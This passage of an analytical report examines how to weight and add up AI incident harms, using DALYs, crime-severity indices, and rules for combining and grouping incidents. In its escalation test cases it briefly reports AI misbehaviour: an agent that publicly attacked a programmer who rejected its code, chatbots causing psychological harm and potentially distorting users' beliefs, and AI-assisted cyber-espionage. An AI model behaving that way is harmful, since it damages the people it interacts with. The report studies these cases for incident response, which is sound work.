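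### Weights that moved

The 2013 revision added 30,660 people from Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden, and extended the list to 235 health states. The weights for conditions in both editions had a correlation of 0.99. The change from the 1990s weights was much larger. The older figures in this table come from *Estimating the effectiveness of a hospital's interventions in India*.

| Condition | 1990s weight | GBD 2010 | GBD 2013 |
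|---|---|---|---|
| Blindness | 0.600 | 0.195 | 0.187 |
| Poisoning | 0.611 | 0.171 | 0.163 |
| Fractured femur, treated | 0.272 | 0.072 | 0.058 |
| Infertility | 0.180 | 0.011 | 0.008 |
| Severe diarrhoea | 0.119 | 0.281 | 0.247 |

An AI error that blinded someone for 50 years would count as 30 DALYs with the old weight and about 9 with the newest. *The Lancet Global Health Commission on Global Eye Health* found nine studies from 1994 to 2015, with weights for blindness ranging from 0.173 to 0.600. It attributes the spread to differences in what the studies tried to measure, how they described blindness, how they framed the question, whom they asked and how they calculated the result. The fall in the GBD's weight also made cataracts look much less important as a global health problem.

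Wording alone can have a large effect on a weight. In the 2010 survey, complete hearing loss had a weight of 0.033. For the 2013 revision, the researchers rewrote the description to include difficulty communicating and relating to other people, and the weight rose to 0.215. When they added incontinence to the description of a treated spinal cord injury below the neck, its weight rose from 0.047 to 0.296.

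The GBD's descriptions usually leave out the cause of a condition. Those for drug dependence were an exception, and Salomon and colleagues suspect that people's disapproval of drug use helped push those weights up. Anyone who commissions new weights for AI harms will face the same problem, and perhaps a worse one. If a description says a person was "deceived by a chatbot", people's opinions about chatbots might well affect the weight.

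Most newer estimates cover a single country or type of condition. Haagsma and Charalampous (2024), in *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands*, surveyed 3,994 Dutch residents with the paired-comparison method. Ouyang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Global estimation of dengue disability weights based on clinical manifestations data*, re-estimated the weights for dengue, which the GBD now covers with its general weights for acute infections. *Pediatric disability weights following injury based on patient-reported data* derived weights for injured children from patients' own reports instead of the public's judgments. The study lacked consistent figures for the health of uninjured 5- to 17-year-olds and had to test norms from a wide range of countries. Any estimate of chatbots' effects on teenagers' health would probably face the same lack of baseline figures.

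Many sets of disability weights are in circulation, so an analyst has to state which one a total uses. Turner and colleagues report that some cost-effectiveness studies still use outdated GBD weights, or weights that the GBD never adopted.

### Age weights and discounting

Until 2010, the GBD counted some years of life more than others. It multiplied each year lost at age *x* by a factor proportional to *x*e^(−0.04*x*), which peaks at 25. A year at 25 counted more than twice as much as a year at 5 or 70. The GBD also discounted future years at 3%. *Dealing with uncertainties in environmental burden of disease assessment* calculates that, at this rate, a healthy year ten years away counted 26% less than one now.

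Sudhir Anand and Kara Hanson called the implications of both practices "unacceptable" in their 1997 critique, *Disability-Adjusted Life Years*. They also objected that the DALY's supporters treated measuring the burden of disease and allocating resources as one task, although the two need different information. They argued that directing money wherever it averts the most DALYs would be unfair.

The GBD dropped age weights and discounting in its 2010 edition, and the World Health Organization followed. But economists who compare health programmes usually still discount health, because if they discounted only costs, a programme could look more cost-effective with every year the government delayed it. In its 2021 guidance, the World Health Organization asks for results both with health discounted at 3% and without discounting.

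That argument is about when to spend money, so it gives little reason to discount in an index of harm that has already happened. With continuous discounting at rate *r*, a loss lasting *L* years counts as (1 − e^(−*rL*))/*r* years. At 3%, the death at the stadium falls from 55 DALYs to 27 and the three injuries fall from 28 to 15, while the two weeks of anxiety stay at 51. The total falls from 134 to 93, and anxiety's share rises from 38% to 55%. An analyst who copied a discounted formula from an old textbook would make the brief harms look worse relative to the permanent ones.

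### Loss of health or loss of welfare

Since 2010, the GBD's weights have been meant to measure only loss of health, so the surveys asked who was healthier, not whose life was going worse. Erik Nord, and later Kristin Voigt and Nicholas King, criticised the new weights. A common objection is that people may not think of a blind or deaf person as being in poor health, even though the condition affects much of that person's life. This would explain the low weights for blindness and deafness in the 2010 survey.

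Other critics doubt that anyone can separate health from its social setting. *The impact of social and psychological consequences of disease on judgments* explains that a symptom that causes few problems in one society may carry enough stigma in another to be profoundly disabling.

Salomon and colleagues replied that the narrower question, about health rather than welfare, has more universal answers. The same injury reduces someone's welfare more in a country without disability insurance, but the loss of health is the same. Many governments also treat health as special, and 135 national constitutions mention it.

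This defence is reasonable for a study of world health but less convincing for AI incidents, because so much of their harm reaches people through their social lives. Suppose a classmate makes a sexual deepfake of a 15-year-old girl, who leaves her school and her friends but never develops a mental disorder. DALYs count her humiliation only to the extent that it makes her ill, so her loss is zero or close to it. If she does become moderately depressed for six months, the loss is 0.2 DALYs, the same as for six months of moderate depression from any other cause.

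### Do the weights devalue disabled people's lives?

Disability-rights critics object to any scale on which a year with a disability counts as less than a full year. Turner and colleagues reply that the current weights measure how healthy a state is, not the worth of the people in it.

Whether that reply succeeds depends on how an analyst uses the weights. When someone dies, the formula counts the years that people of that age can expect to live, whether or not the person was disabled. If the 30-year-old who died at the stadium had been blind, the loss would still be 55 DALYs. But if a regulator estimates how many DALYs a safety measure would avert, saving that blind person averts 55 years of life lost and adds 55 years of blindness at a weight of 0.187, or 10.3 DALYs, for a net benefit of 44.7. The objection is therefore much stronger against using DALYs to choose whom to protect than against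 using them to add up past harm.

A related dispute is about whose judgement should count. People who become paralysed often adapt over time, but the public tends to overlook this when imagining the condition, so weights based on public judgement could exaggerate the loss. Patients could understate it if adapting to lost function makes the loss seem smaller.

### Do the weights hold across cultures?

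Salomon and colleagues regard agreement between countries as the most important finding of the 2012 study. Each survey's results correlated with the pooled results at 0.9 or higher, except in Bangladesh, where the correlation was 0.75. The correlation between the highly educated online respondents and the residents of Pemba Island in Tanzania, few of whom had studied beyond secondary school, was still 0.89. An earlier study of 241 informants in 14 countries had found enough disagreement to question universal weights, but its samples were small and hand-picked.

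Nord thought the study overstated this agreement. *Disability weights from a household survey in a low socio-economic setting* (Neethling, Jelsma and colleagues, 2016) repeated the paired comparisons in Lavender Hill, a poor part of Cape Town, and found weights that differed significantly from the GBD's. The pool of respondents also became less global after the European surveys, when only about one respondent in six came from the four countries with face-to-face interviews.

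The high correlations also cover only the order and spacing of illnesses. The household surveys didn't ask people to compare illness with death, and Salomon and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether people in different countries would make similar trade-offs. An analyst can be fairly confident that people almost everywhere would rank severe depression as worse than a lost leg, but has no comparable evidence that people in Dhaka and Dallas would accept the same number of cases of severe depression to save one life.

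### What DALYs leave out of AI incidents

DALYs measure only health, and most of the harm categories for AI incidents cover other kinds of harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out MIT FutureTech's severity scale in full. Of the scale's ten categories, only physical harm is directly a loss of health. A serious injury, a $500,000 fraud, a leak of 1,000 people's data and interference in an election can all be level 2 on this scale. In DALYs, the injury has a definite value, and the other three are zero unless they make somebody ill.

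Many recorded incidents fall into this gap. Of the 1,498 incidents in the tracker data that Giudici and colleagues analysed, 243 fall under discrimination and toxicity, 196 under misinformation and 112 under privacy and security. In most of these cases, which make up 37% of the total, ill health is probably not the main harm. The largest group, misuse by malicious actors, has 567 incidents and includes frauds, which mainly cost people money.

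DALYs capture little of the harm from the $13,000 voice-cloning scam in Washington. If the victim had moderate anxiety for a month afterwards, the incident would come to 0.011 DALYs, or about four days of healthy life. The total would be the same if the scammers had taken $130 or $13 million, provided the anxiety did not change.

Damage to institutions is even harder to include, because it may have no identifiable victim whose health an analyst could assess. If a fabricated recording changed the result of an election, the DALY total would include any resulting health problems but not the loss to the voters.

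## Weights for fraud, abuse and other harms that are not injuries

Health weights mostly miss misuse by malicious actors, the largest group of AI incidents. This group makes up 38% of the tracker data that Giudici and colleagues analysed. The share of incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, according to MIT, and systems that generate images, voices or video now account for about half of all reports.

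Criminologists have long faced a similar problem in adding up crimes that differ in severity. Sherman, Neyroud and Neyroud, in *The Cambridge Crime Harm Index* (2016), point out that UK police recorded 308,325 shop thefts and 551 murders in 2012/13, so shoplifting had 560 times as much influence on the crime count as murder. Researchers have weighted offences in three ways: by asking the public, by averaging the sentences that courts impose, and by taking sentences from official guidelines.

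### Asking the public

Thorsten Sellin and Marvin Wolfgang published the first well-known scale of crime seriousness in 1964. They asked several groups of people to rate the seriousness of 141 offences with numbers, using their own judgement rather than the law. They then divided each offence's average rating by the average for stealing one dollar. If stealing $1 averaged 17 and stealing $50 averaged 34, stealing $50 scored 2.

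Wolfgang later led a much larger version, which the US Bureau of Justice Statistics published in 1985 as *The National Survey of Crime Severity*. In 1977, interviewers told 60,000 adults that stealing a parked bicycle had a seriousness of 10 and asked them to rate other offences in proportion. Each person rated 25 of the 204 offences. The researchers again rescaled the results so that stealing a dollar scored 1.

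| Offence | Score |
|---|---|
| Bombing a public building, 20 people killed | 72.1 |
| Bombing a public building, one person killed | 43.9 |
| Stabbing someone to death | 35.7 |
| Taking a $10,000 bribe as a legislator | 16.9 |
| Getting $1,000 from someone by threats, without hurting them | 10.3 |
| Forging a signature on a check and cashing it | 7.2 |
| Refusing to hire a qualified person because of race | 6.4 |
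| Making an obscene phone call | 1.9 |

These scores cover harms that have no health weight, such as bribery and discrimination, but they rise very slowly with the size of the harm. For thefts, the score is roughly the number of dollars raised to the power 0.27, so stealing $10,000 scores only about six times as high as stealing $10.

The scores are also hard to compare between countries, which matters for global databases. André Normandeau collected ratings from students in eight countries. A fatal assault scored 8 times as much as stealing a dollar in Taiwan and 117 times as much in the Congo. Pease, Ireson and Thorpe (1975), in *Modified Crime Indices for Eight Countries*, objected that stealing a dollar scores 1 everywhere by construction. If people in a country think petty theft is trivial, all their other scores go up, even if they feel the same as everyone else about killing.

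### Averaging the sentences that courts impose

Canada's statistics agency has published a Crime Severity Index since 2009. An offence's weight is the share of convicted offenders who go to prison, multiplied by their average sentence in days. If 10% of thieves went to prison for an average of 290 days, theft would have a weight of 29. Moreau's *Understanding and using the police-reported Crime Severity Index* gives current weights of 29 for property theft and over 8,200 for murder, so one murder counts as much as about 280 thefts. Statistics Canada's *Examples of weights for the Crime Severity Index* lists the original weights, including 109 for fraud, 172 for luring a minor by computer and 45 for criminal harassment.

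The ONS (2016), the statistics office for England and Wales, added community orders and fines to the formula, because some offences almost never lead to prison and would otherwise have a weight of zero. Shoplifting shows how it works:

- 19% of sentenced shoplifters went to prison, for an average of 56 days.
- 24% got community orders, which the ONS treats as 8 days in prison.
- 17% got fines, which averaged £85. The ONS divides a fine by £88, an assumed day's earnings, so this is 0.96 days.

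The weight for shoplifting is 0.19 × 56 + 0.24 × 8 + 0.17 × 0.96, or about 13. The other 39% of shoplifters got outcomes such as suspended sentences and discharges, which add nothing to the weight.

Average sentences change as judges and laws change. The ONS planned to update its weights every five years and apply the new ones to the whole series, so that a change in sentencing would not look like a change in crime.

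### Starting-point sentences

Sherman and colleagues base their Cambridge Crime Harm Index on the sentencing guidelines for England and Wales, which give judges a starting point for each offence. They take the lowest starting point for someone with no previous convictions and convert it to days in prison. A fine becomes the time it would take to earn the money at the minimum wage. They prefer the guidelines to actual sentences because actual sentences depend on the offender's record, on guilty pleas and on which crimes are in the news.

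| Offence | Days |
|---|---|
| Homicide | 5,475 |
| Rape | 1,825 |
| Robbery | 365 |
| Sexual assault | 365 |
| Fraud | 20 |
| Burglary | 20 |
| Theft from a shop | 2 |

Their main argument for these weights is that police chiefs and ministers are more likely to accept them than an academic's, because Parliament set up the body that writes the guidelines. The weights also cost nothing to collect. Both advantages shrink when the incidents come from many countries, because an English guideline has no special authority over a scam in Washington or a deepfake in Kosovo.

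### When the weighted trend and the count diverge

In Suffolk, recorded crime fell by 17% between 2002/03 and 2015/16, from 73 to 61 offences per 1,000 people, while the ONS's severity score for the county rose by 12%. In Edmonton, the crime rate rose by 3.2% in 2025 while the severity index fell by 6.5%, according to the Edmonton Police Service (2026). Property crime rose by 10.1%, partly because of shoplifting, which has a low weight.

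For England and Wales as a whole, however, the score and the count moved so closely together that the ONS thought the score added little. Weights matter most when the mix of offences changes, and the mix of AI incidents has been changing quickly.

Some of Suffolk's rise in severity was probably not real. In 2014, inspectors estimated that police failed to record 19% of the offences they should have recorded. Recording then improved, especially for violent and sexual crimes, which have high weights. In Nottinghamshire, the crime rate rose by 5% between 2012/13 and 2015/16, while the severity score rose by 30%. Weights can therefore amplify a change in recording. If the editors of an AI incident database started searching harder for deaths linked to chatbots, a weighted total would rise by more than a simple count would.

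Changes in what police record can also lower an index. Canada's severity index fell by 5% in 2025, and the second-largest contributor was a 21% fall in recorded child sexual abuse material. But Statistics Canada's *Police-reported crime statistics in Canada, 2025* (2026) warns that police may lack the resources to investigate every case they identify, partly because generative AI has made the cases more numerous and complex. Part of the fall in the index may therefore have occurred because police had more cases than they could investigate.

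Sherman and colleagues deal with part of this problem by leaving out crimes that police find on their own initiative, such as drug possession, because counts of those crimes mostly measure police effort. An analyst of AI incidents could leave out records that editors found through a deliberate search, such as the Kosovo cluster, at least when comparing years.

### Are two offences twice as serious as one?

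All three kinds of index add up weights, so they assume that two identical offences are twice as bad as one. Pease, Ireson and Thorpe tested this in 1974 by asking people about someone who commits the same offence twice within a short time. Pease and colleagues reported the following year that only 32% thought this was twice as serious as committing it once. In 1978, Wagner and Pease also criticised adding up the components of a single complex offence, such as the theft and the injury in a violent robbery.

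Wolfgang's team used the national survey to check whether the score for a complex offence matches the sum of the scores for its parts. People gave a kidnapping with a $1,000 ransom a score of 24.5, but the separate scores for the kidnapping and the money add up to 27.6. The gap widens as the ransom grows. For $10,000, the team's fitted line gives 25.6 and addition gives 32.9. For small harms, addition gives a slightly lower score than the fitted line. A minor injury plus a $1,000 theft scores 7.6 by addition and 9.3 on the fitted line.

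The team concluded that addition works well enough in practice, because very few ordinary crimes involve losses above $10,000. This reasoning applies less well to AI-enabled fraud, where a single loss can reach millions of dollars. The survey also tested only a few combinations of offences.

The scores are much further from additive for deaths. In the survey, a bomb that injured nobody scored 24.5 and one that killed a single person scored 43.9, so the death added 19.4. If each death added the same amount, a bomb that killed 20 people would score about 412, but it scored 72.1.

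Harm can still add up when public ratings of it don't. Two people who each lose $5,000 have lost $10,000 between them. More likely, the ratings don't add up because people are judging how wicked or shocking an act is, and a thief who steals twice in an afternoon doesn't seem twice as wicked. The tests are therefore good evidence against summing public ratings, but weak evidence against summing losses.

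*Sentencing Multiple- Versus Single-Offence Cases* (Dhami, 2021) explains that under the "totality principle", courts aim to show mercy to people they sentence for several offences at once. Someone convicted of 100 frauds is therefore unlikely to get 100 times the sentence for one. The crime indices nevertheless multiply the weight for one offence by the number of offences. That is a reasonable way to measure harm, but it is the statisticians' decision and doesn't carry the courts' authority.

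### Converting a voice-clone scam

The table applies each method to the $13,000 scam in Washington, in which the caller reportedly used a cloned voice. The last column gives the number of such scams that would count as much as one death.

| Source of weight | Scam | Death | Scams per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public ratings, 1977 | About 13 | 35.7 | 3 |
| Canadian sentences, 2009 | 109 days | 7,042 days | 65 |
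| Cambridge starting points, 2016 | 20 days | 5,475 days | 274 |
| Money | $13,000 | $14.2 million | 1,092 |

The first row counts the scam as a theft of $13,000 and the death as a fatal stabbing. It is not adjusted for inflation since 1977, which would lower the scam's score to about 8. The money row uses the US Department of Transportation's value for preventing a death. Even without the public ratings, the results differ by a factor of 17.

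The two rows based on sentences don't reflect the amount stolen, so a $130 scam and a $13 million scam would both count as 20 days in the Cambridge index. Sherman and colleagues suggest splitting offences into bands of seriousness, which would help. An analyst could also borrow the ONS's rule for fines and divide the loss by a day's earnings. If a pound is worth $1.30, the Washington victim lost £10,000, or 114 days at £88 a day. The rule was designed for punishing offenders, but it also makes sense for victims as the time an average earner would need to replace the money, though a poorer victim would need longer.

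Financial loss is a better basis than a health weight for comparing frauds, provided that victims report their losses. It leaves out distress, such as the fear of a man tricked into thinking his daughter is in trouble, which a health weight could cover.

### Converting a batch of sexual images

Suppose a man uses an AI tool to make sexual images of 20 adult colleagues without their consent and posts them online. For simplicity, each victim counts as one offence here, although counting the whole batch as one offence, or each image as a separate one, would give very different totals.

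Neither the 2016 Cambridge list nor Canada's 2009 examples include this offence. When the ONS had no usable sentencing data for an offence, it used the weight of a similar one, such as perjury for libel. An analyst might do the same for the images, using the weight for criminal harassment or sexual assault.

| Weight for each victim | Total for 20 victims | Equivalent number of scams |
|---|---|---|
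| Canada, criminal harassment: 45 days | 900 days | 8 |
| Canada, least serious level of sexual assault: 211 days | 4,220 days | 39 |
| Cambridge, sexual assault: 365 days | 7,300 days | 365 |
| Money, if each victim spends $2,000 | $40,000 | 3 |

Sexual assault is probably too severe a comparison because the man never touched anyone, but harassment seems too mild for images that may stay online for years. Choosing between them changes the total almost fivefold, even within the Canadian list. The Cambridge index has changed since 2016, and the Cambridge Centre for Evidence-Based Policing's *What is the Cambridge Crime Harm Index?* links to documents on the new offences, so an analyst should look there first for a closer match.

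Money is a worse measure of harm here than it was for the scam. The $2,000 is an invented figure for counselling and help with removing the images, and the harm to a victim who can't afford either would count as zero. Humiliation has no market price, and though courts sometimes award damages for it, they do so only to victims who can identify the culprit and afford to sue. The ONS considered basing its own weights on the costs of crime or on public opinion data, but rejected both because the methods were too complex or the data not detailed enough.

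### Blame and harm

Sentences depend on what offenders intended as well as on the harm they caused. In Canada's 2009 weights, murder counts as 7,042 days and manslaughter as 1,822, although the victim dies in both cases. Attempted murder counts as 1,411 days, 13 times as much as fraud, even if the victim is unhurt.

Sherman and colleagues wanted to measure harm separately from blame. Using starting points removes the effect of the offender's criminal record, so a first robbery counts the same as a fiftieth. But it can't remove the effect of intent, because intent is often part of the definition of the offence. In their list, causing grievous bodily harm with intent has a starting point of 1,460 days, while assault causing actual bodily harm has 20.

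The problem is worse for AI incidents, because many are accidents. If a robotaxi kills a pedestrian and nobody has committed a crime, the sentence is zero days. MIT reports that the share of intentional incidents rose every year from 2021 to 2025, so an index with sentence weights would have tended to rise even if the average victim had suffered no more. An analyst can avoid this by giving the same harm the same weight whatever its cause, such as 5,475 days for every death. The weights would no longer reflect what a court would do, but they would measure harm more closely.

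### Biased decisions and elections

Discrimination in hiring is usually a matter for civil courts, so it has no prison sentence to use as a weight. The 1977 survey gives a score of 6.4 for an employer refusing to hire someone because of race, slightly less than for stealing $1,000. But that score is for a deliberate refusal, whereas a biased hiring tool may discriminate without anyone intending it.

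Suppose such a tool unfairly rejects 1,000 people who applied for ten jobs. Adding up the public ratings gives 6,400, the same as 179 fatal stabbings, which is absurd. Measured in money, the net loss could be zero, because the rejected applicants lost at most ten salaries between them and ten other people earned those salaries instead. This measure is hardly better, because it ignores the unfairness.

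Damage to elections is even harder to weight. None of the 204 offences in the survey concerns an election, and the closest is probably the legislator's bribe, at 16.9. Sentencing data doesn't help either. The ONS found no usable sentences for treason in five years of data, so it gave treason the same weight as violent disorder. If a fabricated recording changed the result of a national election, its maker might receive a short sentence or none, and the voters' loss would not be counted.

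Researchers could run a new survey asking people to rate how serious biased decisions and election harms are. The ratings would probably be too close together to sum meaningfully, though, since people have rated 20 deaths as only 1.6 times as serious as one. For now, it seems better to leave these harms out of the weighted sum and publish their counts by severity level next to it.

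## Combining several harms within one incident

An analyst who has a weight for every harm still has to combine the harms within a single incident. Suppose a government's AI system wrongly accuses thousands of families of benefit fraud. A grader gives it a 3 in each of four categories: financial loss, privacy, differential treatment and civil rights. In another incident, faulty dosing software kills 150 patients. The grader gives it a 4 for physical harm and finds no more than negligible harm in any other category.

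When one incident causes several harms, an analyst can score it by the worst harm, by the sum of the harms, or by that sum capped at a maximum. The analyst can also keep a separate grade for each harm.

| Rule | Benefits (weights 1, 2, 3, 4) | Dosing (weights 1, 2, 3, 4) | Benefits (weights 1, 10, 100, 1,000) | Dosing (weights 1, 10, 100, 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst harm | 3 | 4 | 100 | 1,000 |
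| Sum | 12 | 4 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Worst harm plus half the rest | 7.5 | 4 | 250 | 1,000 |
| The same, with the extra capped at 0.9 | 3.9 | 4 | 100.9 | 1,000 |
| Full profile | Four 3s | One 4 | Four 3s | One 4 |

The scores leave out harms graded 1 because a 1 on the MIT tracker can mean no harm. If those grades counted, an incident that caused no harm would score 13, one point for each of the tracker's 13 categories.

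### The worst harm or the sum

MIT FutureTech told the experts in its survey to use the highest severity level if several types of harm were possible. Under this rule, the dosing incident ranks above the benefits scandal with any weights that rise with severity. The ranking doesn't depend on the distances between levels, but it does require a 4 in one category to be worse than a 3 in another. A $150 million trading loss at a hedge fund would also be a 4, so it too would outrank the benefits scandal, which many people would reject.

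Under the worst-harm rule, only the most severe harm affects the score, so the benefits incident would score the same if the system had only leaked the families' data. A single grading mistake can also determine the whole score. If a grader has a 3% chance of overrating each of 13 categories, independently of the others, an incident with no real harm has a 33% chance of being overrated in at least one.

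Adding the harms accounts for breadth, but the ranking then depends on the weights. The benefits incident ranks higher only if a level 4 harm counts less than four times as much as a level 3 harm. Addition makes sense when the weights are amounts of harm, such as dollars or DALYs, because a family that loses its savings and falls ill has suffered both losses. It is much harder to defend when the weights are just the severity grades.

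### A limit on secondary harms

In *Dominant-Harm-Anchored Severity Scoring Engine for AI Incident Classification*, Singh proposes that the worst harm in a security incident set the base score and that the other harms add half their combined weight, up to a fixed cap. The cap is meant to stop several minor harms from adding up to a severe one.

A cap on what secondary harms add to the score keeps an incident below those at the next severity level only if the cap is smaller than the gap between the two levels' weights. With weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the gap is 1, so a cap of 0.9 keeps the benefits incident just below the dosing incident. But half the weight of a single level 2 harm is 1, which exceeds the cap, so adding one such harm raises the score as much as adding five.

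The cap is unnecessary if each level has more than seven times the weight of the level below. An incident with harms of the same grade in all 13 categories scores 1 + 12/2 = 7 times the weight of one harm, so lower-level harms together always score less than a single harm at the next level up.

### Keeping the profile

Giudici and colleagues argue that a single score loses information. Each incident in their tracker data has 30 grades, one for each combination of ten categories and three pathways. Changing only the pathway can change which category looks worst, as malicious content ranks highest for direct harm but financial harm ranks highest for inferred harm.

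If the analyst keeps the profile, one incident outranks another only if it is at least as bad in every category and worse in at least one. Neither the benefits incident nor the dosing incident outranks the other under this rule. The rule avoids comparing a privacy breach with a death, but it leaves many pairs of serious incidents unranked. Thirteen categories with five levels each allow about 1.2 billion different profiles.

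The tracker displays its results by category, which suits readers interested in one kind of harm. The MIT Risk Repository notes that the counts overlap, so adding them across categories would count some incidents more than once. The benefits incident, for example, would appear at level 3 in four categories.

### Categories that overlap

Adding the harms within an incident also assumes that each category measures something different. In MIT FutureTech's definitions, misinformation appears at level 2 under both toxic content and democratic norms. Level 4 of differential treatment is "systemic oppression", and level 4 of civil rights is systematic rights violations. It is hard to imagine systemic oppression without systematic rights violations.

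Suppose an election deepfake gets a 2 for toxic content and a 2 for democratic norms. If the weights equal the grades, its sum is 4. When the tracker's designers added a category for epistemic harm, the same deepfake could have gained another 2, which would have raised its sum to 6 and left its worst grade at 2, although the harm had not changed.

An incident can receive several severity grades without double counting. A scam victim can lose money and also become afraid to answer the phone, and a refund would undo only the loss. To test whether two harms are separate, an analyst can reasonably ask whether one could be repaired while the other remained.

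If two categories fail that test, the analyst can put them in one group, take the worst grade in each group and add those grades together. The Injury Severity Score does something similar when it counts one injury in each of the three worst-hit body regions. The multiplication rule for DALYs combines separate conditions in one person, so it would still count the same distress twice if it were recorded under two names.

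Singh's design has one multiplier for the number of people affected and another for how far the damage spread. It applies only the larger one to the score, which avoids one kind of double counting outside the harm categories.

### A test on ten real incidents

Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, give the full version of their escalation procedure, which uses a worst-harm rule. An assessor applies eight criteria in order:

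1. Was AI a cause of the incident?
2. Is the system in scope?
3. Has AI given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, has someone stolen a dangerous model's weights, or has a developer lost control of a system?
4. Does the incident belong to a wider pattern? If so, the assessor grades the pattern as a whole.
5. Has harm in any single category reached level 4?
6. Does the harm's spread across borders call for an international response?
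7. Does permanent harm have consequences in other countries?
8. Was there a near miss that could have reached level 4 and could recur in other systems?

A yes to the third, fifth or seventh question leads to international escalation. A yes to the sixth can lead to escalation or an alert, and a yes to the eighth leads only to an alert.

Five of the ten cases escalated: cyber-espionage by a state-sponsored group using Anthropic's Claude Code, the sexual deepfakes made with Grok, psychological harm from chatbots, a Russian military intelligence influence campaign, and a related effort to plant disinformation in chatbots' training data. Two cases led to alerts: the exposed database on a platform for AI agents, and the agent that publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its code.

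The researchers discarded the remaining three incidents. They discarded an alleged ricin plot in India because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part, and the British Columbia school shooting because they treated ChatGPT as a possible way to detect the danger rather than a cause. They discarded the Israeli military's reported use of AI to choose targets in Gaza because it was military, although they estimated its severity at 5, the highest in the test. That last decision doesn't follow from the procedure as written, because the second criterion excludes no domain.

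The Grok and chatbot cases show the weakness of applying a threshold to each category separately. Both had several 3s but no 4, and the procedure had no way to combine the grades. According to the researchers, both escalated because the harm crossed borders, not because of its severity. Regulators in twelve jurisdictions had opened investigations into the Grok images. A national scheme that copied the level 4 threshold without the cross-border test would have missed both cases.

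The researchers graded these cases inconsistently. In their discussion, they put the Grok images at 4 or 5 when taken together, but in their summary of the test results they give the group a 3. In the same summary, they give the chatbot case a 4, citing deaths and hospital admissions, but in the main text they report that neither case reached 4. Other assessors would probably find grouped harms just as hard to grade.

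One remedy is to define psychological harm better, so that a severe case gets a 4 in at least one category. Another is to count how many categories reach a lower threshold. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers digital failures at financial firms, takes this approach. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) classifies an incident that affects critical services as major if it meets two or more thresholds, such as those for affected clients and duration. Some malicious intrusions count as major without meeting two thresholds.

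For AI incidents, an equivalent rule might require a score of 4 in one category or 3 in at least two. Both the Grok and chatbot cases would pass, and the analyst would need no weights. The rule could still count the same harm twice where categories overlap. DORA has the same problem, because any media coverage meets its threshold for reputational damage, and a failure that affects 100,000 clients is likely to make the news.

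A counting rule could also escalate many more incidents over time. The number of incidents with moderate or high severity in several categories rose every year from 2012 and almost doubled from 2023 to 2024, according to the MIT Risk Repository. Part of that increase must come from the growth of the database.

### One incident or 150

The dosing incident gets a 4 only because the analyst treats the 150 deaths as one event. If the patients died one at a time in different hospitals, an editor could just as well file 150 incidents, each scored 3.

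| | One incident, 150 deaths | 150 incidents, one death each |
|---|---|---|
| Highest grade | 4 | 3 |
| Incidents at level 4 or above | 1 | 0 |
| Total, weights 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 | 450 |
| Total, weights 1, 10, 100, 1,000 | 1,000 | 15,000 |
| Deaths | 150 | 150 |

Splitting the incident lowers the highest grade but raises both weighted totals. Only the number of deaths stays the same. A total in deaths, dollars or DALYs doesn't depend on how an editor divides events into incidents, provided nobody counts the same harm twice. This is a strong reason to use amounts of harm where they are available.

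Editors can also split an incident by type of harm. Suppose newspapers report the false fraud accusations in March and the leak of the families' data in June, and editors record the benefits scandal as four incidents with one harm each. If each harm has a weight of 3 on a scale of 1, 2, 3 and 4, a total that counts only the worst harm in each record rises from 3 to 12. A total that adds all the harms is 12 in both cases, so it is less sensitive to how editors split the incident.

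The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which Paeth and colleagues discuss, is a real case much like the benefits example. A discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud. An editor could treat the whole scandal as one incident or each family's case as a separate one. It is unclear when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use, and the harm has no obvious end, since many children went into foster care.

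Sometimes a database has to combine several harms in one record because the available reports don't separate them. For example, the AIID has a single record for a US investigation into Tesla's Autopilot that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents. Investigators and journalists often group such crashes without giving enough detail to tell them apart. On MIT FutureTech's scale, a dozen deaths and a single death both score 3.

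The Grok images raise the same problem on a much larger scale. Each image might be only a 2 or a 3, so an analyst who graded millions of them separately would find no severe incident. But their combined weight would exceed that of almost everything else in the database.

### Grouping by root cause

A written rule for grouping incidents at least makes these decisions consistent.

| Rule | What the incidents share | Time limit |
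|---|---|---|
| AIID variants, McGregor and colleagues | Causes, AI systems and similar harms | None |
| DORA, European Commission | Apparent root cause | At least two within 6 months |
| Escalation procedure, Gomez and colleagues | Technical cause, such as the same model | About 30 days |
| | Context, such as companion chatbots | About 60 days |
| | Behaviour, such as flattery by different models | About 90 days |

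The AIID proposed variants to save editors work, not to measure severity. Each variant gets the original incident's number plus a suffix, so the tenth repeat of incident 500 might be 500.10. An analyst who adds up incidents and ignores the suffixes gives a system that misidentified one person the same weight as a system that misidentified 10,000.

DORA's rule is better suited to measuring severity because firms assess the combined effect of recurring incidents. Suppose a large bank has three half-hour outages of a critical service in four months, all with the same cause. Each affects a different 40,000 clients and costs €40,000. None meets the threshold of 100,000 clients or €100,000, but together they affect 120,000 clients and cost €120,000, so the bank has to report them as one major incident. Most firms must check for such groups every month, and the European Union designed its reporting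 template to include them. The Commission reasons that repeated small failures can reveal a serious weakness in how a firm manages risk.

AI incidents are harder to group than bank outages, because a bank can see all its own outages but a developer can't see its competitors' incidents. Gomez and colleagues think only a central body could reliably match incidents that share a behaviour or context. Time limits are also a problem, because investigators linked the parts of the Russian influence campaign months or years after they happened, and the procedure has no way to reopen an expired window.

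By contrast, if the definition of root cause is broad enough to include "hallucination", an assessor could combine thousands of unrelated chatbot errors into one severe incident. That incident would continue for as long as each new error occurred within 90 days of the last.

### Harms with no discrete event

Some harms, such as psychological harm from chatbots, have no separate events to group. OpenAI's 500,000 at-risk users are about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users. Anthropic's researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it could distort users' beliefs, values or actions. They found severe potential for this in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations and mild potential in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. Moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025.

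These figures measure warning signs, not the number of people harmed. But if chatbots cause even a small share of the distress, no editor can say when the incident began or whether it is over. Singh's *Cryptographic Hash-Based Incident Deduplication with Architecturally-Separated Acute and Chronic Harm Classification* proposes giving each incident one field for immediate harm and another for harm that accumulates. This helps when a slow harm follows from a known event, but not when there was no event.

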